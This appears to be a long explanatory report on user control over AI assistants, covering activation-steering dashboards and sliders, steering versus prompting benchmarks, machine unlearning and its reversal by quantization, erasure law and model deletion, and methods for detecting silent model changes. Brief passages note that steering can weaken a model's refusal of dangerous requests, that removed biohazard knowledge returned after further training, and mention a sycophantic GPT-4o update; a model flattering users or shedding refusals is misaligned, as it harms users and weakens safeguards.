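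To steer the chatbot, the researchers trained a second set of probes on the activations at the end of the user's message. They then asked the chatbot 30 questions per attribute, steering it towards opposite values, such as an older adult and an adolescent. GPT-4 could tell which answer was which for 93% to 100% of the questions. The first set of probes was slightly better at reading the attributes, but when the researchers steered with its directions, GPT-4 could tell the answers apart for only 80% to 93% of the questions, so a direction that is good for detecting an attribute isn't necessarily the best one for changing it.

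The dashboard appeared beside the chat. It showed the most likely value for each attribute with a confidence percentage, or "unknown" until the chat contained enough information. Users could fix a value at 100% or 0% and have the chatbot answer again.

Nineteen people, most of them students or researchers, tried the system. They asked for advice on an outfit for a friend's birthday party, a travel itinerary and an exercise plan. They did one task with an ordinary chatbot, one with the dashboard visible, and one where they could also change the dashboard's values. After six turns, the system's guesses about their age, gender and education were right 78% of the time. Over all turns, the guesses were right 70.4% of the time for men and 58.6% for women.

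Even when the model misclassified a person, the dashboard could still correctly explain the model's behaviour. For example, one man kept receiving suggestions for dresses, and the dashboard showed that the model had classed him as female.

Nearly half the participants used the controls to find biased answers. When one of them set his socioeconomic status to low, the chatbot shortened the ten-day Maldives trip he had requested to eight days. Three people said they got more detailed answers after setting their gender to male. A single changed answer could be due to chance, but the researchers' own tests produced similar cases. In one, the chatbot first suggested both direct and connecting flights to Hawaii, then claimed there were no direct flights after the researchers set the user's socioeconomic status to low.

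Participants wanted to see the model's guesses about them, rating this 6.1 out of 7 on average, and wanted the controls almost as much. Five were uncomfortable that the chatbot was making such guesses, and seven worried about privacy. One woman used the controls to get around the model's bias, but was sad that the settings that gave her a better answer didn't match who she was. The study was too small, and its participants too highly educated, to show how most people would react.

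### Newer displays and sliders

Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration*, built an interface that shows users the chatbot's own traits, such as empathy, toxicity and sycophancy. It reads the activations of a small Llama model at the end of each user message and updates six scores before the reply begins. Users can't change the scores.

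In a test of the display, 246 Americans rated a chatbot's traits before and after a ten-minute conversation with it. Some saw no display, some saw a fixed one, and some saw the live version. People who saw either display gave ratings about a third of a standard deviation closer to the scores, and the live version did better than the fixed one. Only people without a display became more confident that they could predict the chatbot.

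The study's measure of accuracy is weak because it treated as correct the same kind of scores that the live display showed. One participant asked for advice on making friends, found the chatbot very kind, and gave it the highest possible rating for empathy, although its empathy score had been negative on every turn. The researchers treat this as the participant's error, but the score could have been wrong. They had checked the scores against system prompts written to produce different levels of each trait and found a close fit, but that doesn't establish that a kind reply with a negative score is unempathetic. The researchers themselves warn that a display becomes misleading if its readings don't match the model's behaviour.

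*DimSteer* (Mallavarapu and Gu, 2026) gives writers sliders that steer the model. For each writing task, the software generates 30 drafts and finds the directions in which the model's activations differ most between them. Another language model compares drafts from the two ends of each direction and gives the direction a name, such as "Formality" or "Urgency". Moving a slider adds that direction to the activations, up to 1.5 times their original length.

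Sixteen people revised drafts with the sliders and with ordinary prompts. The median rating for mental demand was 2 out of 7 with sliders and 5 with prompts, and tasks took an average of 3.2 minutes with sliders and 5.7 with prompts. Participants felt equally successful with both. Fifteen disagreed that they would have thought to request the same changes in a prompt. This is an advantage over custom instructions, which require people to know what they want and find words for it. But the study compared sliders with typed prompts, so it can't show whether steering is better than a slider that writes an instruction into the prompt.

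### Steering compared with prompting

*AxBench* compares methods more directly. Wu and colleagues tested 500 concepts on two of Google's Gemma models, asking each model to follow ordinary instructions while working a concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into the reply. A language model gave each reply three scores from 0 to 2, for presence of the concept (C), relevance to the instruction (I) and fluency (F). The overall score was their harmonic mean, 3/(1/C + 1/I + 1/F), which falls to zero if any of the three is zero. A method therefore couldn't score well by inserting the concept and ignoring the instruction.

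Prompts written by another language model averaged 0.894, compared with 0.615 for fine-tuning with Low-Rank Adaptation and 0.543 for the best steering method. Steering with the difference between average activations scored 0.239. Prompting's lead over steering was much wider on the larger model.

The study also tested sparse autoencoders, separate networks that break activations down into many features, which researchers then label with concepts. The autoencoders scored 0.165, but Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue in *Steering LLMs?* that poor labels were partly to blame. With better-chosen features and labels, they got results close to those of Low-Rank Adaptation, though still behind prompting. They call steering a form of controlled damage to the model and consider it more useful for research than for products.

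Newer steering methods have since narrowed or reversed the gap with prompting. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) reports that its A-PSR method beat prompting on *AxBench* for both Gemma models. A-PSR expressed the concepts more clearly, but its answers on the smaller model were noticeably less relevant. In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026), the paper's method lost to prompting on *AxBench* but beat it on tests of truthfulness, personality and emotion. Steering may therefore work better for traits than for topics, which matters for users who mainly want to change an assistant's tone.

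Yang and colleagues compared 23 methods on the same two Gemma models and measured a wider range of side effects, testing knowledge, mathematics, bias and resistance to misuse as well as fluency and relevance. No steering method made the models express the concepts more strongly than prompting did without also causing greater side effects overall. A-PSR scored higher for the concepts on the larger model but had worse side effects. These are small models from 2024, and prompting may have an even larger advantage in current assistants, which companies train heavily to follow instructions.

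### Running downloaded weights

Researchers can run these experiments because they have the weights. Users who download a model can also write its system prompt, fine-tune it, read its activations and steer it, and no provider can replace it without their knowledge. Small models don't need much hardware. Mallavarapu and Gu ran their four-billion-parameter model on a single modest graphics processor, though each slider change took about 15 seconds.

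None of this gives users control over ChatGPT or Claude, because the companies keep the weights of their main models. To get that control, users have to accept a different and often weaker model and fix its problems themselves. They also lose any safety checks that a provider runs outside the model.

### Whether providers should offer steering controls

A provider could let users steer a model without releasing its weights by running the model itself and giving users only the sliders. Chen and colleagues' study gives the best reason to do so. Participants discovered assumptions they would otherwise have had to guess at, including kinds of bias the researchers had not expected. A visible control also lets people decide which assumptions they want. For example, the man who received suggestions for dresses would have welcomed a stereotypical answer if the chatbot had known his gender.

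A slider can change more than its label describes. In Mallavarapu and Gu's study, participants generally agreed that the labels described the changes, but they were close to neutral on whether the sliders changed only what the labels described.

To measure the side effects of steering, Ong and colleagues steered three models towards one behaviour at a time and scored the replies on 67 behaviours. They found a significant effect in 33% to 50% of the pairs of steered and scored behaviours they tested, typically of 0.20 to 0.25 points on a four-point scale. Steering in random directions changed the scores by only about 0.007 points. Much of the pattern was a trade-off between elaborate and terse replies. In one model, steering towards initiative changed 36 other behaviours.

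The effects between traits were not always symmetric. Steering one model towards thoroughness made it disclose more uncertainty, but steering it towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. A user who turned up a slider labelled "honest about doubt" could get shallower answers without knowing why.

Steering a model for a harmless purpose can also make it less likely to refuse dangerous requests. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) proposes finding the part of a steering vector that causes this and removing it. In earlier work the paper cites, a vector's similarity to the refusal direction predicted the loss of safety, but Ong and colleagues found no such relationship in their models. A provider therefore shouldn't rely on that check alone.

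A provider could limit each slider's range and test its side effects before release. Ong and colleagues' forecasting method could help the provider decide what to test, since it correctly predicted whether a behaviour would increase or decrease in 68% to 78% of the cases it flagged. For a common request such as shorter answers, though, a slider that adds an instruction to the prompt would probably be simpler and safer.

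## Removing data a model has already learned

Suppose a user told an assistant about a medical diagnosis last year, when her settings allowed training on her conversations, and now wants the company to remove that conversation. The company can delete it from storage. But if the company has already trained a model on it, that training slightly changed the model's weights, and neither deleting the conversation nor turning the setting off reverses the change.

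### Why OpenAI kept deleted chats

Even deleting a stored chat can take longer than a user expects. For part of 2025, a court order required OpenAI to keep chats that people on its consumer plans had deleted, which it would usually erase within 30 days.

The New York Times sued OpenAI in late 2023, alleging that the company trained its models on the newspaper's articles without paying for them. In May 2025 Ona Wang, a federal magistrate judge in New York, ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs that it would otherwise delete. According to MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025), she wanted to know whether deleted chats contained a disproportionate share of the evidence of copyright infringement. For example, someone who used ChatGPT to get an article without paying might be especially likely to delete the chat. According to the law firm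 Duane Morris, OpenAI asked the court to reconsider or narrow the order, but the court refused within days.

Willison pointed out in *OpenAI slams court order to save all ChatGPT logs, including deleted chats* that the order also covered temporary chats. According to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), the order affected everyone on the Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans and most companies using the API, but not customers on the Enterprise and Edu plans. It also did not affect API customers with a "zero data retention" agreement, because OpenAI never stored their prompts or replies and so had nothing to preserve.

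On October 9, 2025, the judge approved an agreement that ended OpenAI's general duty to keep newly deleted chats as of September 26. Engadget's *OpenAI no longer has to preserve all of its ChatGPT data* notes that the new order had exceptions. OpenAI had to keep preserving output from certain accounts, and in late October it still held some data from April to September 2025, excluding conversations from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. OpenAI said it stored the data separately, that only a small legal and security team could open it, and that it was not handing the data over at that time. An American who deleted a chat in June 2025 would have seen it disappear from her account, while OpenAI kept a copy that she couldn't see or erase.

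### What removal from the weights would mean

No particular weight stores the user's conversation. Each step of training starts from the weights that the previous step produced, so an early example has some influence on every later adjustment, and the company can't simply subtract it. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, therefore defined success by comparison with a model that never saw the data. Let d be the user's data and D everyone else's. T stands for training and U for the removal procedure. Removal succeeds if, for every set S of possible weights,

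P[U(T(D + d), d) is in S] = P[T(D) is in S]

The definition compares probabilities because training involves random choices, such as the order of the examples, so each run produces different weights. Training on the data and then removing it must produce any given result exactly as often as training without it.

Approximate versions of the definition allow a small difference between the two sides. A common one requires the left side to be at most e^ε times the right side plus a tiny number δ, and vice versa. With ε = 0.1 and a negligible δ, neither side's probability can be more than about 11% higher than the other's.

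Under either definition, an auditor can't confirm removal just by inspecting the finished weights, because models trained on the same data can have different weights, and identical weights can result from different data. The evidence has to come from the procedure, so the auditor also needs training records.

The simplest procedure is to delete the data from the training set and retrain the model from scratch. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) describes this as often prohibitively expensive for today's largest models. A company could save up requests and handle them together in one training run, but people would then have to wait. California's privacy law gives businesses 45 days, extendable to 90, to respond to a deletion request.

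### Training in shards

Bourtoule and colleagues proposed a cheaper procedure called SISA, for Sharded, Isolated, Sliced and Aggregated training. A company has to set it up before it trains the model:

1. Divide the training data into separate parts, called shards, so that each example is in only one.
2. Train a separate model on each shard.
3. Within each shard, add the data in slices, and save a checkpoint before each new slice.
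4. To answer a question, ask all the models and combine their answers, for example by majority vote.

When someone asks for deletion, the company removes their example, returns to the checkpoint saved before training on the slice that contained it, and retrains only the affected model from there. The other models were not trained on the example, so they need no change.

With 20 equal shards, one deletion means retraining on at most 5% of the data. The saving shrinks as requests accumulate. If n deletions fall at random among k shards, the expected number of shards affected is

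k(1 − (1 − 1/k)ⁿ)

Twenty deletions handled together affect about 12.8 of the 20 shards on average, or 64% of the data. Sixty deletions affect about 19 shards, or 95%. This fits Bourtoule and colleagues' finding that sharding saves time only while the number of requests is less than three times the number of shards. Beyond that point, slicing still saves some time but requires storing more checkpoints.

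They tested the method with 20 shards of 50 slices each:

| Data | Deletion requests | Speed-up over full retraining | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase (shopping records) | 8 | 4.63 times | Under 2 percentage points |
| SVHN (photos of house numbers) | 18 | 2.45 times | Under 2 percentage points |
| ImageNet (photos of many kinds of object) | 39 | 1.36 times | 19.45 percentage points |

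Accuracy fell on ImageNet because the task is difficult and each model was trained on only a twentieth of the data. Starting from a model already trained on other data reduced the drop in accuracy to about 2 points, but deletion then doesn't cover the data used to train that starting model.

A single user's data can also be spread across many shards. If a company assigned 100 of her conversations to shards at random, removing them would mean retraining almost all 20 models. It would be better to keep each person's data in the same shard.

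According to *Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (2021), SISA's exact guarantee holds if deletion requests don't depend on the models the company has published. But requests could easily depend on them, for instance if people ask for deletion after seeing a model repeat their words. The paper proves guarantees for that situation with a modified scheme that draws each shard independently of the others.

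Researchers still develop SISA, but mostly for smaller models. *Machine Unlearning for Class Removal through SISA-based Deep Neural Network Architectures* (2026) uses it to remove whole categories from an image classifier. For a chatbot, a company would have to run many models to write a single reply, each weaker than one trained on everything. Bogen and colleagues also point out that nobody can apply such a method to models already trained in the ordinary way, including large language models.

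### Adjusting the weights instead

Most research on language models therefore focuses on changing the existing weights. The simplest method, gradient ascent, reverses the usual training goal by adjusting the weights to increase the error −log p on the passages to forget, where p is the probability the model assigns to them.

The method has no natural stopping point, because −log p keeps growing as p, the probability the model assigns to the text, approaches zero. It is 4.6 when p is 0.01 and 9.2 when p is 0.0001. The software can keep lowering p long after the model has stopped producing the text, and this can damage the model's other abilities because they depend on the same weights.

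Negative preference optimization reduces this problem. It adapts a technique for training models on people's choices between two replies, treating the text to forget as a rejected reply with no preferred alternative. It minimises

(2/β) log(1 + (p/p₀)^β)

Here p₀ is the probability that the original model gave the text, and β is a setting. At first p equals p₀, and the method pushes the probability down as strongly as gradient ascent does. With β = 1, the push weakens to 18% of that strength when p reaches a tenth of p₀, and to 2% when p reaches a hundredth. *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) warns that both methods can still remove too much and make the model less useful. Developers therefore often also train the model on other text in the ordinary way to preserve what it should keep.

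Two benchmarks from 2024, TOFU and MUSE, became standard tests of these methods. TOFU uses question-and-answer pairs about 200 invented authors, so a model can't have learned about them in pretraining. Researchers fine-tune a model on all the authors and then try to remove some. They fine-tune another model without those authors and test statistically whether the two models respond alike.

MUSE tests data removal on news articles and the Harry Potter books. It measures whether a model can continue a passage word for word and answer questions about the content. It also uses membership inference, which infers from a model's behaviour whether a text was in its training data. Membership inference can show that removal went too far. If the model assigns a passage a far lower probability than similar text it was never trained on, the gap is a sign that someone tried to remove the passage.

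Both benchmarks compare behaviour, which is weaker evidence than the definition of removal requires. Two models can answer every test question identically and still differ in what a determined person could extract from them.

### Knowledge that comes back

Quantization, which providers use to save money by rounding a model's weights, can undo unlearning. *QUAIL* (2026) explains that rounding to N bits divides the range of the weights into 2ᴺ steps, and that a change to a weight often disappears if it is smaller than half a step.

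Suppose weights run from −1 to 1 and unlearning moves one of them from 0.26 to 0.28. Quantizing to 4 bits gives 16 steps of 0.125, so both values round to 0.25, and the quantized model has the same weight as if the unlearning had never happened. With 8 bits the steps are about 0.008, so the two values round to different numbers.

Unlearning methods tend to make small changes to a model's weights because larger ones would damage the rest of the model. In tests with MUSE's news articles, *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) found that unlearned models kept on average about 13% of the original model's knowledge of the material, but about 54% after 4-bit quantization, which rounds the weights. A model that never saw an article might still guess some answers from other news, so some remaining knowledge is not in itself a failure.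 But rounding can't teach a model anything about the articles, so most of the knowledge that returned must have been in the weights all along.

In the Low-Rank Adaptation paper's tests on Llama 2, 8-bit models stayed close to the full-precision results. Unlearning by gradient ascent seemed to persist even in 4-bit models, but only because it had changed the model so much that the model became less useful.

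Further training can also bring removed knowledge back. Bogen and colleagues cite work in which researchers made a model forget information about biological hazards, then trained it on harmless, unrelated text. Its ability to answer the dangerous questions returned. A provider that keeps fine-tuning its models could therefore remove someone's data and later restore some of its effect with an ordinary update.

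Some newer methods survive quantization better. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) reports results on both parts of MUSE, where lower scores mean the model remembers less. On the news articles, 4-bit quantization raised the knowledge score from about 19 to 29 and the verbatim recall score from about 1 to 6. Neither score rose on the books. *KUDA* (2026) found no consistent recovery at 8 or 4 bits, though its 4-bit models lost some general ability. Each paper tested its own method, and neither result shows that the method would survive further training or proves that the data's influence is gone.

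A provider should therefore test the version it will deploy, and test it again after each update. If it releases the weights, it should also expect other people to quantize them, which takes no special prompts and no access to the original training software.

### Removing data and suppressing outputs

Bogen and colleagues argue that even a method that met the definition perfectly would not do everything people expect of it, because removing data from a model, stopping the model from producing certain outputs and complying with a law are different goals.

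A model can produce information that its developer has removed, because it generalises from what remains. The image generator CommonCanvas was trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licences, but it can still draw something that looks like Mickey Mouse because those pictures included people's own photographs of the character. A model that was not trained on a woman's medical records might still infer her condition from her age and address if it was trained on data about people like her. A user can also paste removed information into a prompt, and the model can then reason about it as if it had never been removed.

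Suppressing an output doesn't remove the data from the model. A filter that blocks replies containing a phone number leaves the weights unchanged, and the company may have to keep the number so that the filter can recognise it. Filters also make mistakes, and someone who downloads the model can run it without them.

Whether removing data or blocking outputs matters more depends on the complaint. If a person objects that a company trained a model on her photographs without her consent, filtering the model's outputs doesn't address that. Retraining without the photographs may satisfy her, even if the new model can still draw someone who looks like her. If she is afraid that strangers will get her home address from a chatbot, blocking the address helps her more than retraining, which might not stop the model from giving it.

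A company could argue that a filter is enough to meet some legal duties, and Bogen and colleagues partly agree. They compare filtering to a 2019 ruling in which the EU's Court of Justice required Google to remove certain links from the search results people saw in EU countries, but not necessarily to delete the underlying data. Courts might likewise accept reasonable efforts to keep personal data out of a chatbot's replies, and judge those efforts by how hard the data is to extract afterwards. A filter would probably not satisfy a law that explicitly requires a company to remove the data from its training set.

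Better methods would not remove the difference between these goals, so this part of the argument should continue to hold. Bogen and colleagues also predicted that technical solutions were unlikely to improve much soon. The newer results on quantization are a partial exception, but they address only one of the weaknesses.

### Erasure under European law

Article 17 of the GDPR gives people the right to have their personal data erased in certain circumstances, for example when a company has processed it unlawfully. Exceptions include some kinds of research and data that a company must keep by law. The right clearly covers a stored conversation, but whether it covers a model's weights depends partly on whether the weights contain personal data.

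The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which coordinates the national authorities, addressed that question in December 2024 at the request of Ireland's regulator. Under the EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if it is very unlikely that anyone could extract the data from the model or obtain it, intentionally or not, through queries. The test takes into account all the means that the company or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. Authorities have to decide case by case, and a company's claim that its model is anonymous is not enough.

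This makes the technical failures legally important. If a developer releases the weights and relies on unlearning to make them anonymous, quantization seems to be one of the means it has to consider, because so many people routinely quantize models.

Whether a model is anonymous also affects what an authority can do about unlawful training. If a company can demonstrate that a model is anonymous and that running it involves no personal data, the GDPR does not apply to running it, even if the training was unlawful. Otherwise, the unlawful training may affect whether the company can lawfully keep using the model. In either case, the authority can fine the company for the training or order it to erase the data it used unlawfully. If the company can't erase only part of the data set, the authority can order it to erase the whole set, the model or both. Any such order must be proportionate, and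 the authority can consider whether retraining would solve the problem.

The EDPB lists output filters and techniques that try to remove or suppress personal data among the measures that can help a company justify its use of the data under "legitimate interests". It doesn't prescribe a method of unlearning or say that a filter satisfies a request for erasure. Another measure on the list is letting people report that a model has reproduced their data and explain how to make it do so again. Someone who finds her address in a chatbot's reply can help by saving the exact prompt, the reply, the date and the name of the model, since a company can test a specific example much more easily than a general complaint.

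The UK kept the right to erasure in its own version of the GDPR when it left the EU. The EDPB's opinions do not bind the British regulator, so a company can't assume that an answer the Irish regulator accepted would also settle a complaint in the UK.

### American orders to delete models

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has sometimes required companies to destroy models, a remedy called algorithmic disgorgement. The law firm Mintz (2024) traces it to the FTC's 2019 case against Cambridge Analytica, which had obtained Facebook users' data unlawfully. The company had to delete any algorithms that originated "in whole or in part" from the data.

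The case of Everalbum, which made a photo storage app, is closer to the situation of someone using an AI assistant. The FTC alleged that the company had turned on facial recognition for most users without asking and had kept the photos of people who deactivated their accounts, despite promising to delete them. Under the 2021 settlement, Everalbum had to delete those photos and the models and algorithms it had developed with its users' photos and videos. According to Mintz, the company had ninety days to destroy the models.

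Deleting a model removes a person's data from it without the need for unlearning. It also destroys what the model learned from everyone else, including people who gave permission, so deleting a general-purpose assistant would be far more drastic than deleting a small facial recognition system. Even so, *Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement* describes how regulators and litigants have sought model deletion in a growing range of cases.

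The FTC now seems less willing to order companies to delete models. The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 told the agency to review past orders and try to change or cancel any that unduly burden AI innovation. That December, the FTC set aside an order against Rytr, a company whose software wrote customer reviews, according to Skadden's *The FTC Enters New Chapter In Its Approach To Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The Rytr order did not involve deleting a model, but the same policy could affect orders that do. In March 2026, Commissioner Mark Meador said that people regard deleting data and algorithms as "the more extreme measures", but added that all options remained available, according to Law360's *US FTC could be headed away from data deletion remedies*.

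The FTC announced a settlement with the dating site OkCupid, which had given users' photos to the AI company Clarifai in 2014 to train facial recognition models. OkCupid agreed only not to misrepresent its privacy policies. Reuters' *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny* (2026) reports that Clarifai, which the FTC had not accused of wrongdoing, certified in April that it had deleted three million photos. Clarifai then told a member of Congress that it had also deleted the models trained on them. It had held the photos for about twelve years, and it did not answer Reuters' questions about how many models it had deleted or how long they had been in use.

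## Detecting that a model has been changed

People can learn about a change to an AI system from the company's notices or from their own tests. Notices take little effort to read, but the company decides what goes into them. Tests can detect changes the company didn't announce, though they work much better through an API than in a chat app.

### What companies disclose

Release notes list new models and features by date, and retirement notices give the date an old model will stop working. Developers who use an API can often choose a dated version, such as gpt-5-2025-08-07, and keep it until the provider retires it, which they call pinning.

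*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) used public documents and ordinary API access to score such practices at nine companies that sell access to their own models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Scores ranged from 8 (Meta) to 23 (OpenAI) out of 37, with an average of 16.4. One researcher did the scoring, and a co-author checked whether the evidence supported it.

Developers get much better information than ordinary users. All nine companies gave the versions in their APIs dated or otherwise distinct names, but none of the seven that also ran a chatbot disclosed which dated version the chatbot was using. A developer can test a new version before switching, and stay on the old one for a while if the new one does badly. ChatGPT users have less choice. Some can stay on an older model such as GPT-5.6 Sol, but that product name doesn't show whether OpenAI has since updated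 the version behind it.

To stay on one version of a model, developers have to pin a dated version name rather than an alias, which the provider can point at a different version later. DeepSeek kept the alias "deepseek-chat" for 19 months while the model behind it changed across ten documented releases. Only two of the nine companies published a central list of which dated version each alias stood for.

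Even when a model's name includes a date, customers have to trust the provider, because no company in the study gave outsiders a way to confirm that the system answering their requests was the one in its safety report. OpenAI's report on GPT-5 discusses "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main" without linking them to the dated versions in the API. Anthropic came closest. It said it evaluated the final released version of Claude Opus 4.7, though some of its figures for dangerous capabilities were the highest across several internal versions.

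Eight of the companies published release notes, but these covered launches and prices more reliably than changes in behaviour. Fewer than half of the companies documented behaviour changes version by version, and only two flagged changes that affected safety. Dated copies of published system prompts fill part of this gap, but Anthropic publishes only its core prompt, so two identical copies don't prove that nothing changed.

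Retirement dates can differ between companies that offer the same model. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own API on April 20, 2026, while Amazon's Bedrock service listed it until September 10. A developer who depended on the model could have kept using it for another 143 days by switching to Bedrock, but the same model can behave differently on another host. Microsoft's Azure, for example, adds a content filter to OpenAI's models by default.

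Replicate, another hosting company, identifies each model version by a hash, a short code computed from the version's contents. Any change to the contents would produce a different hash, and older versions stay available. Abraham and Bucknall take this as evidence that firmer guarantees are technically possible, although customers still have to trust Replicate to run the version it names.

### Changes without notice

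Release notes can't warn users about changes that a company didn't plan. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) cites public posts about three changes to Grok's system prompt in 2025. According to the posts, rogue employees made two of the changes and a bad update caused the third.

A company can also be unaware of a fault, as Anthropic was for weeks in 2025 while bugs affected up to 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. If each request had a separate 16% chance of hitting the fault, ten test requests would miss it about 17% of the time. A tester who did hit it would probably see only one or two poor replies, which a model with no fault could easily produce too.

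### Comparing samples of replies

The most obvious test is to ask a model the same questions every day and see whether its score changes, but this gets expensive. A project called DailyBench tested five models four times a day but stopped after 40 days because the tests cost $5 a day.

Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin developed a method called model equality testing, which doesn't require anyone to mark answers. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, explain how it works. The tester collects replies to the same prompts from before and after a suspected change, then counts how many tokens match, position by position, in each pair of replies. The test statistic is

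A + B − 2C

Here A is the average number of matches between two earlier replies, B is the average between two later replies, and C is the average between an earlier reply and a later one. If nothing has changed, all three should be about equal and the result close to zero. If the replies are 50 tokens long, A and B are both 20, and C is 17, the result is 6.

To find out whether 6 is more than chance would produce, the software pools all the replies, splits them at random into two groups and recomputes the statistic. It does this perhaps a thousand times. If only 20 of the random splits give 6 or more, the tester can be fairly confident that the system has changed.

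The method needs no special access, but it can miss small changes. Cai and colleagues tested whether it could distinguish models from versions quantized to 8 bits. With smaller models, it detected the quantized version less than 20% of the time and usually about 5% of the time, which is also its false alarm rate. It did better with larger models, but its detection rate fell when only a fifth of the replies came from the quantized version. A provider could therefore make detection harder by sending only some requests to a cheaper model.

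Writing style is an even less sensitive test. *You've Changed* (Dima, Foulds and colleagues, 2025) could tell several of OpenAI's older models apart by comparing features such as emotional tone and variety of vocabulary. But when Cai and colleagues trained classifiers to separate a model's replies from those of its quantized version, the classifiers were right only about half the time, no better than chance.

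### Comparing probabilities

Comparing token probabilities reveals small changes far more cheaply. Chauvin and colleagues send a model the single letter "x" and request one token in reply, along with the logarithms of the probabilities of the most likely tokens. Rounding makes these numbers vary slightly between identical requests, so they average each token's values over several requests before and after a possible change, then average the before-and-after differences across tokens.

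Suppose the value for "Hello" moves from −0.50 to −0.62, and the value for "Hi" from −1.20 to −1.05. These are differences of 0.12 and 0.15, which average 0.135. As in model equality testing, the software then shuffles the readings between the two groups to see how often chance alone gives an average difference that large.

To test the method, the researchers made 290 altered versions of five small models by fine-tuning them, deleting some of their weights or adding random noise. They measured each test's accuracy by its ROC AUC, which is the probability that the test gives a changed model a higher score than an unchanged one. Guessing has an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect test has an AUC of 1. Their method's AUC was 0.915, compared with 0.670 for model equality testing. At the prices OpenAI charged for GPT-4.1, checking every hour for a year would cost $0.14 with their method and $146 with model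 equality testing.

They then monitored 189 endpoints, each one provider's service for one model, for over four months. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models whose weights are public. A hosted service can evidently change even when it runs a model with published weights, because the host still chooses the software, the number format and sometimes the model itself.

None of the changes was on OpenAI's 19 endpoints, which the researchers had monitored for a combined total of almost seven years. This is good evidence that those API versions were stable, but not that ChatGPT was, because OpenAI can use different versions there and adds its own instructions.

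Only 23% of the endpoints that responded on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many providers, returned probabilities at all.

### Prompts with two nearly tied answers

Where probabilities aren't available, a tester can look for prompts where a small change to the model can change the output text. Chauvin and colleagues do this with a later method, Black-Box Border Input Tracking (B3IT), which uses prompts for which the model's two most probable first tokens are tied or very nearly tied.

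A model gives every possible token a score, and the software converts the scores into probabilities. For two tokens with scores z₁ and z₂, the ratio of their probabilities is

p₁/p₂ = e^((z₁ − z₂)/T)

where T is the temperature. Suppose "Yes" and "Sure" have equal scores, so that each comes up half the time. An update now raises the score of "Yes" by just 0.01. At a temperature of 1, "Yes" comes up 50.25% of the time, and a tester would need hundreds of thousands of replies to notice. At a temperature of 0.001, "Yes" becomes about 22,000 times as likely as "Sure", so "Sure" practically disappears.

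The test depends on the tie. If "Yes" had started two points ahead, the model would have produced it every time at that low temperature, both before and after the update, and the tester would have seen no change.

Rounding makes exact ties common enough to find, though they ought to be extremely rare because a score could be almost any number. Rounding also lets the first word vary at a temperature of zero.

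B3IT has two stages:

1. **Find the ties and record them.** The software sends many very short prompts, three times each, at the lowest available temperature. It keeps the prompts that get more than one first word. With two equally likely words, three tries reveal the tie 75% of the time. The software then sends each chosen prompt 50 times to record how often each word appears.
2. **Check them again later.** The software sends the chosen prompts a few more times. If a word has disappeared or a new one has appeared, the system may have changed.

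A word can also disappear by chance. For a prompt with two equally likely words, n reference samples and m later samples, the probability of a false alarm is at most

2(½)ⁿ + 2(½)ᵐ

With 50 reference samples, the first term is negligible. With three later samples, the second is 2 × ⅛, or 25%, because three tosses of a fair coin all land the same way a quarter of the time. Hourly checks could therefore produce about six false alarms a day. With ten later samples, the limit falls to about 0.2%. The test would hardly ever miss a tie that had collapsed to a single word, because the 50 reference samples would almost certainly contain both words.

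Combining several prompts also reduces false alarms. Chauvin and colleagues used five prompts with three later samples each. Instead of applying the yes-or-no rule, they measured how far the word frequencies had moved, averaged over the prompts. If a prompt's two words were evenly split at first, this distance is 0.5 when all three later samples agree and about 0.17 when they split two to one. If the model has not changed, all five prompts would give unanimous results only about 0.1% of the time.

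In the experiments, sampling five prompts ten times each worked better than sampling one prompt fifty times, although in theory fifteen later samples of one prompt would give even fewer false alarms. One likely reason is that an update can leave one tie almost unchanged while breaking others.

B3IT reached a ROC AUC of 0.9 on nine small models that the researchers had altered, with hourly checks costing about $2.20 a year. The closest method that also used only the models' text output, a version of model equality testing, reached 0.88 and cost $67 a year. B3IT scored 0.87 even when the alteration was a single step of fine-tuning.

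The researchers also tried B3IT on commercial services and found suitable prompts on up to 78% of 131 endpoints. Separately, they checked 53 endpoints once a day for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. One matched an entry in the public changelog of the hosting company Together AI, which had redirected requests for an older Mistral model to an entirely different model. Two more might have come from a similar replacement of a DeepSeek model, but the researchers had no confirmation of those or of the other five.

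A change counted as lasting only if it followed at least four stable days and persisted for at least four more. This rule filters out noise, but it could also exclude a real change as brief as OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update.

### What an alarm leaves open

These tests can't distinguish a change of model from a change of graphics processor. In one of the 37 suspected changes, the tokens had changed but their probabilities had not, probably because of a superficial change in how the software converts tokens into text. When the researchers asked four companies about earlier alarms, xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius AI said they could not share details. Nebius AI added that it makes changes regularly.

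An alarm also doesn't show whether a change matters. A model that was equally likely to say "Yes" or "Sure" can start to favor one without giving worse answers. To find out whether a change matters, people have to test the model on the work they use it for. *Test Before You Deploy* proposes that companies building on a model write down how it must behave, test each kind of risk separately, and block an update that fails. A clinic that uses a model to draft letters might check that every dose in the draft matches the patient's record. In the paper's early trials, targeted tests revealed declines that didn't show up in overall scores.

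A test that raises no alarm is weaker evidence, because the model may still have changed. A provider might shorten replies at busy times by making the model more likely to stop, and a test that checks only the first word could miss this. The provider could also recognise test prompts and send them to the original model, though it would risk greater embarrassment if caught.

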